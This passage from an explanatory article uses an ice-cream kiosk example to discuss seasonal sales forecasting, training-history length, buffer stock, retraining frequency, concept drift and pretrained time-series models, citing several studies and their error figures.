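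Even with calendar inputs, 13 weeks of data are too few, because they cover only a quarter of the yearly cycle and many different waves can fit that quarter when the data are noisy. The table shows the RMSE of the sine and cosine regression when the seller fits it to 13 weeks or to two years. The formula is correct in both cases, so the 13-week fit's extra error comes only from estimating three coefficients from too little of the year.

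| Weeks ahead | Fitted to 13 weeks | Fitted to two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 53 | 25.4 |
| 13 | 128 | 25.4 |
| 26 | 135 | 25.4 |

Half a year ahead, the 13-week version is barely more accurate than a constant forecast of 300 units a week, which has an RMSE of 144.

The history should also cover whole years. The last 78 weeks may contain two summers and one winter, which makes their average about 342 units instead of 300.

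Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, varied the length of the training history on eight sets of retail sales. One of their models was LightGBM, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees. It forecast better with two years of history than with one on seven of the eight sets. On Walmart's sales, its error fell from 0.844 to 0.697, on a scale that divides forecast errors by the usual change from one day to the next. Going from three years to five changed the error by at most 0.012 on the six sets that had both. A second year repeats the seasons but also doubles the data, so some of the improvement may come from averaging out noise. Iyer and Dabbeeru did not test histories shorter than a year.

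### Keeping the season while updating the level

When the supermarket takes a fifth of the customers, the old level is wrong but the shape of the year may still be right. The seller can keep the old seasonal curve and multiply it by one factor, estimated from the weeks since the change:

factor = Σ(curve × actual sales) / Σ(curve²)

With eight weeks of sales, from week 43 to week 50, the standard error of this factor is about 0.04. The seller would estimate it at about 0.80 and could forecast next July's peak seven months in advance, at about 400 units, give or take 20. A model trained only on the weeks since October would have no summer data.

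The factor is right only if the supermarket takes the same share all year. If the kiosk's July tourists never go to the supermarket, the summer forecast will be too low, and the seller won't find out until June.

The same correction makes the forecast worse when the season is only late. In week 17 of a season running three weeks late, it would cut the July forecast by about a quarter, although July sales will be almost normal.

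Forecasters need similar care when giving old records less weight. If the weight halves every four weeks, sales from 52 weeks ago count 1/8,192 as much as this week's, so last summer's sales barely affect the model. If the weight halves every year, they still count about half as much.

### How much extra stock to hold

Suppose the seller wants enough stock to meet demand in 90% of weeks. On a bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie below the average plus 1.28 standard deviations. Noise alone has a standard deviation of 25 units, so the seller needs to stock 32 units more than the forecast.

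If the seller orders before the season starts, and its timing has a standard deviation of three weeks, the timing adds a typical error of 49.6 units. The two errors are independent, so their squares add:

√(49.6² + 25²) ≈ 55.6 units, and 1.28 × 55.6 ≈ 71 units

The 71 units are an average over the year, and few weeks need exactly that many. Week 17 needs about 93 because sales are changing fast, while week 30 needs about 39. Holding 71 units in both weeks would be enough in 84% of week 17s and 99% of week 30s. The bell curve is only an approximation, especially near the peak, where no change in timing can lift expected sales above 500.

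The buffer can shrink as the seller learns the date. One sales figure from late April cuts the average requirement from 71 units to about 39, and four of them cut it to about 34, almost the level for noise alone. A good weather forecast also helps if it narrows the range of possible dates. The seller therefore does better to order late, or to place several small orders instead of one large one.

When a seller orders for several weeks at once, random errors partly cancel, but a timing error makes the forecast wrong in the same direction every week. Over four weeks, the buffer for noise only doubles, from 32 units to 64. An order covering weeks 15 to 18 needs a buffer of about 350 units to cover both noise and timing.

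The 90% target depends on the costs of shortages and leftovers. In a simulation of store orders, Iyer and Dabbeeru link a target of r to a shortage that costs r/(1 − r) times as much per unit as a leftover. At 90%, a unit short costs nine times as much as a unit left over. Alam and colleagues use cost ratios of 0.7 for shortages and 0.3 for leftovers, which imply a 70% target. With that target, a forecaster would need only 13 extra units to cover noise alone.

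### Why forecasting the peak too late costs more

Suppose the seller orders exactly the forecast amount each week, and the forecast peak is three weeks early or late. Ignoring noise, orders exceed demand by about 1,200 units over half the year and fall short by the same amount over the other half.

If the forecast peak is too early, a surplus builds up in the freezer from early February to early August. The seller uses it up over the following months, when demand exceeds the forecast, and so loses no sales. If storing an ice cream costs 2 cents a week, the average surplus of 600 units costs about €620 over the year.

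If the forecast peak is too late, the shortage comes before the surplus. About 1,200 customers leave without an ice cream in the first half of the year, and the autumn surplus comes too late to serve them. At €1 per lost sale, the seller loses €1,200, pays about €310 to store the surplus, and starts the next year with 1,200 unsold ice creams.

The difference between the two mistakes depends on how long the product keeps. If it spoils within a week, no unsold stock carries over, so either mistake loses 1,200 sales and wastes 1,200 units. When in doubt, an ice cream seller should lean towards the earlier date, but a seller of fresh strawberries doesn't have this reason to do so.

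### How often to retrain

Many companies retrain on a fixed schedule, whether or not demand has changed. Dharmawardane, Sillanpää and Holmström (2021), in *High-frequency forecasting for grocery point-of-sales*, questioned this practice using daily sales of 1,164 product-store combinations. They used TBATS, a method that represents the weekly and yearly cycles with waves. They trained it on 828 days and forecast the next 18 weeks, either all at once or with retraining every four weeks.

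The table compares their errors with those of a planning-software company, whose method updated its forecasts every four weeks. A relative error below 1 means the error was smaller than the company's. "Extreme bias" means that forecasts for a product were far too high or far too low overall.

| Products | Relative RMSE, retrained | Relative RMSE, not retrained | Extreme bias, retrained | Extreme bias, not retrained |
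|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sellers that keep about a week | 0.94 | 0.97 | 5% | 22% |
| Fast sellers that keep about 5 days | 0.74 | 0.82 | 4% | 31% |
| Slow sellers that keep about 10 months | 1.06 | 1.12 | 22% | 47% |
| Slow sellers that keep about 5 years | 1.03 | 1.13 | 36% | 48% |

In the study by Dharmawardane and colleagues, skipping retraining raised the errors of TBATS by 4% to 11% and left many more products with a large bias. Both versions modelled the seasons, so retraining probably helped mostly by picking up changes in level. It may also have improved the seasonal estimates, since the 828 days of data cover only a little more than two yearly cycles. Dharmawardane and colleagues stress that 18-week forecasts for fast sellers beat the company's more frequent ones, but that comparison is less fair because the company used a different method.

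Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, found a smaller loss of accuracy. He tested ten models, each trained on many products together, on 28,298 daily series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. The models had calendar inputs, so they too could represent the season. Over a year of testing, never retraining raised point-forecast error by less than 5% for every model except CatBoost. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%.

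The penalty may be smaller partly because Zanotti's models kept receiving new sales figures even when he didn't retrain them, while the 18-week grocery forecasts received none. Zanotti also describes demand in both of his datasets as stable, without marked drift. His results therefore support leaving a model alone when little has changed, but give little guidance on what to do after a change such as a supermarket opening next door.

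On the Walmart data, long gaps between retraining harmed the forecast ranges more clearly than the point forecasts. A seller who uses such a range to set buffer stock may therefore need to update the range more often than the point forecast.

Dharmawardane and colleagues propose monitoring forecast errors and retraining only when they pass a threshold, but they didn't test this. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tested a similar rule on forecasts of computing capacity. Retraining after a drift alarm was usually about as accurate as retraining every month and took less time. One early retraining produced poor forecasts because the model had too few observations from after the change. The kiosk would have the same problem. An alarm three weeks after the supermarket's arrival would leave only three new figures, which is enough to roughly estimate one factor but not a new seasonal curve.

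### Do methods for handling drift improve forecasts?

A gain from drift handling is hard to interpret if the original model did not account for seasonality. The new method may only have adapted to a seasonal change, such as the arrival of summer, which calendar inputs would have captured better.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating series with no season. They trained one LightGBM model on the whole record and another on the latest 200 observations, then mixed the two forecasts. One version sets the weights from the latest errors:

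weight of the recent model = (error of the full model)² / [(error of the full model)² + (error of the recent model)²]

If the full model's latest forecast was off by 60 units and the recent model's by 20, the recent model gets 90% of the weight. Their other version changes the weights in small steps. For each type of drift, they simulated 2,000 series of 2,000 observations each and forecast the last 350 observations one at a time. The table gives the average RMSE.

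| Drift | Mixed in small steps | Mixed by latest error | Best standard method | LightGBM on the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Incremental | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Gradual | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.30 |

Adjusting the weights in small steps worked best throughout. Setting them from a single error makes them react to noise. If a coach party makes the full model miss by 40 units and the recent one by 10, the recent model gets 94% of the weight the following week, although the underlying pattern hasn't changed.

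The simulated drift may also be milder than it sounds. Liu and colleagues made each series by joining two records from the same type of process, in which every value depends on the three before it. The records differed in their starting values and random draws. If they also had the same coefficients, the series jumped where the records met, but the relation between past and future values stayed the same.

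Alam and colleagues added drift to real Walmart sales data by changing the sales of a random fifth of the products in early January 2016. They then retrained the models that the change affected most. Total errors rose from 4.8% of sales to 19.2% after the change and fell to 5.7% after retraining. Their model already accounted for seasonality, so the improvement shouldn't come from tracking it.

These figures are hard to rely on, however. Elsewhere in the paper the error after retraining is 6.9% for mild drift and 9.8% for severe drift, so the average cannot be as low as 5.7%. The starting error also looks too small. An average miss of 1.31 units and an error of 4.8% imply average sales of about 27 units. If customers bought independently, chance alone would cause an average miss of about 4 units, or 15%.

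Alam and colleagues let their system choose a retraining window of 30, 60, 90 or 180 days. None of these covers a year, so the retrained models could lose the seasonal pattern. Using last year's sales as an input reduces that risk, but the test covered only the 113 days after the change. It ended in April, so it couldn't show how well the retrained models would forecast the next summer or Christmas.

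### Can pretrained models do the work?

Some newer forecasting models need no training on the seller's records. Their developers train a large neural network on many unrelated series, and the model then forecasts a new series from its past values. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that the model's parameters stay fixed in this "zero-shot" use.

Reports differ on how good these models are. *$t_0$* (2026), written by the developers of one of them, states that the best now beat tuned single-task models on public benchmarks. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as competitive with finely tuned models but not better.

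Iyer and Dabbeeru found that a tuned LightGBM usually forecast retail sales more accurately than several pretrained models, including Google's TimesFM. They tested the models on nine datasets from four retailers, forecasting eight weeks ahead for weekly data and 28 days ahead for daily data. The table shows the errors for one dataset from each retailer. The "plan" is information about future prices, promotions and events.

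| Sales data | LightGBM | TimesFM with the plan | TimesFM, past sales only | Sales one season earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, daily | 0.697 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 1.146 |
| Favorita (Ecuador), daily | 0.448 | 0.501 | 0.518 | 0.662 |
| Breakfast foods, weekly | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.691 | 1.038 |
| Cheese at a Chicago chain, weekly | 0.532 | 0.612 | 0.727 | 1.187 |

TimesFM beat the simple seasonal forecast on all nine datasets, but it beat LightGBM only on breakfast foods, and only with the plan. LightGBM had one advantage, because Iyer and Dabbeeru tuned it for each dataset and used the pretrained models as published. Public test data can favour the pretrained models if they were trained on it. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (2025) reports that TimesFM and Chronos, another pretrained model, were trained on data from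 M4, a well-known forecasting competition.

A year ahead, TimesFM did much worse on the Walmart data, with an error of 1.708 against 0.839 for LightGBM and 1.064 for repeating sales from one season earlier. One possible reason is that it received only the last 512 days of sales, less than one and a half yearly cycles. A pretrained model given too little history has the same problem as the seller with a short training window.

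For a kiosk in its first year, a pretrained model may still be a good choice, because LightGBM would have almost no data to train on. The pretrained model's training data may include many other summer products, although the model can't predict that this kiosk's customers are about to leave for the supermarket.

### Has a model that adapts by itself met drift?

Suppose the kiosk's sales up to April are lower than usual, and a pretrained model uses them to predict a summer peak three weeks later than usual. The model has adjusted to the late season without retraining, so the late season isn't drift for this model under Hinder and colleagues' definition, but it is under Žliobaitė's.

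*CLOUDADV* (2026), a paper on cloud computing, makes the practical argument that a zero-shot model doesn't need retraining when the workload changes, because it has no fitted parameters to become stale. But that doesn't mean it will forecast well. The seller's four-week average has no fitted parameters either, and its RMSE is 51 units in an ordinary year.

Adapting also takes time. In *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), two pretrained models at first missed a sudden drop in a series from business records, then gradually adjusted, while a conventional model fitted to the data did not adjust. This was one plotted example, and it doesn't show whether such models can tell a late season from lost customers. *SWIFT* (2026) warns that repeatedly updating a model's parameters during use can make errors accumulate when the data are noisy.

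The seller therefore needs a standard for judging whether the model has coped. They could run the model on past years and compare its errors in early, late and normal seasons. The model has coped reasonably well if its RMSE rises for a few weeks in April of a late season and then returns to about 25 units, but not if the errors stay high until autumn.

Even with such a standard, the definition doesn't count the loss of a fifth of the kiosk's customers as drift if the model quickly adjusts to the new level without retraining after the supermarket opens. That makes sense for deciding whether to retrain, but the kiosk's owner still needs to know about the lost customers.
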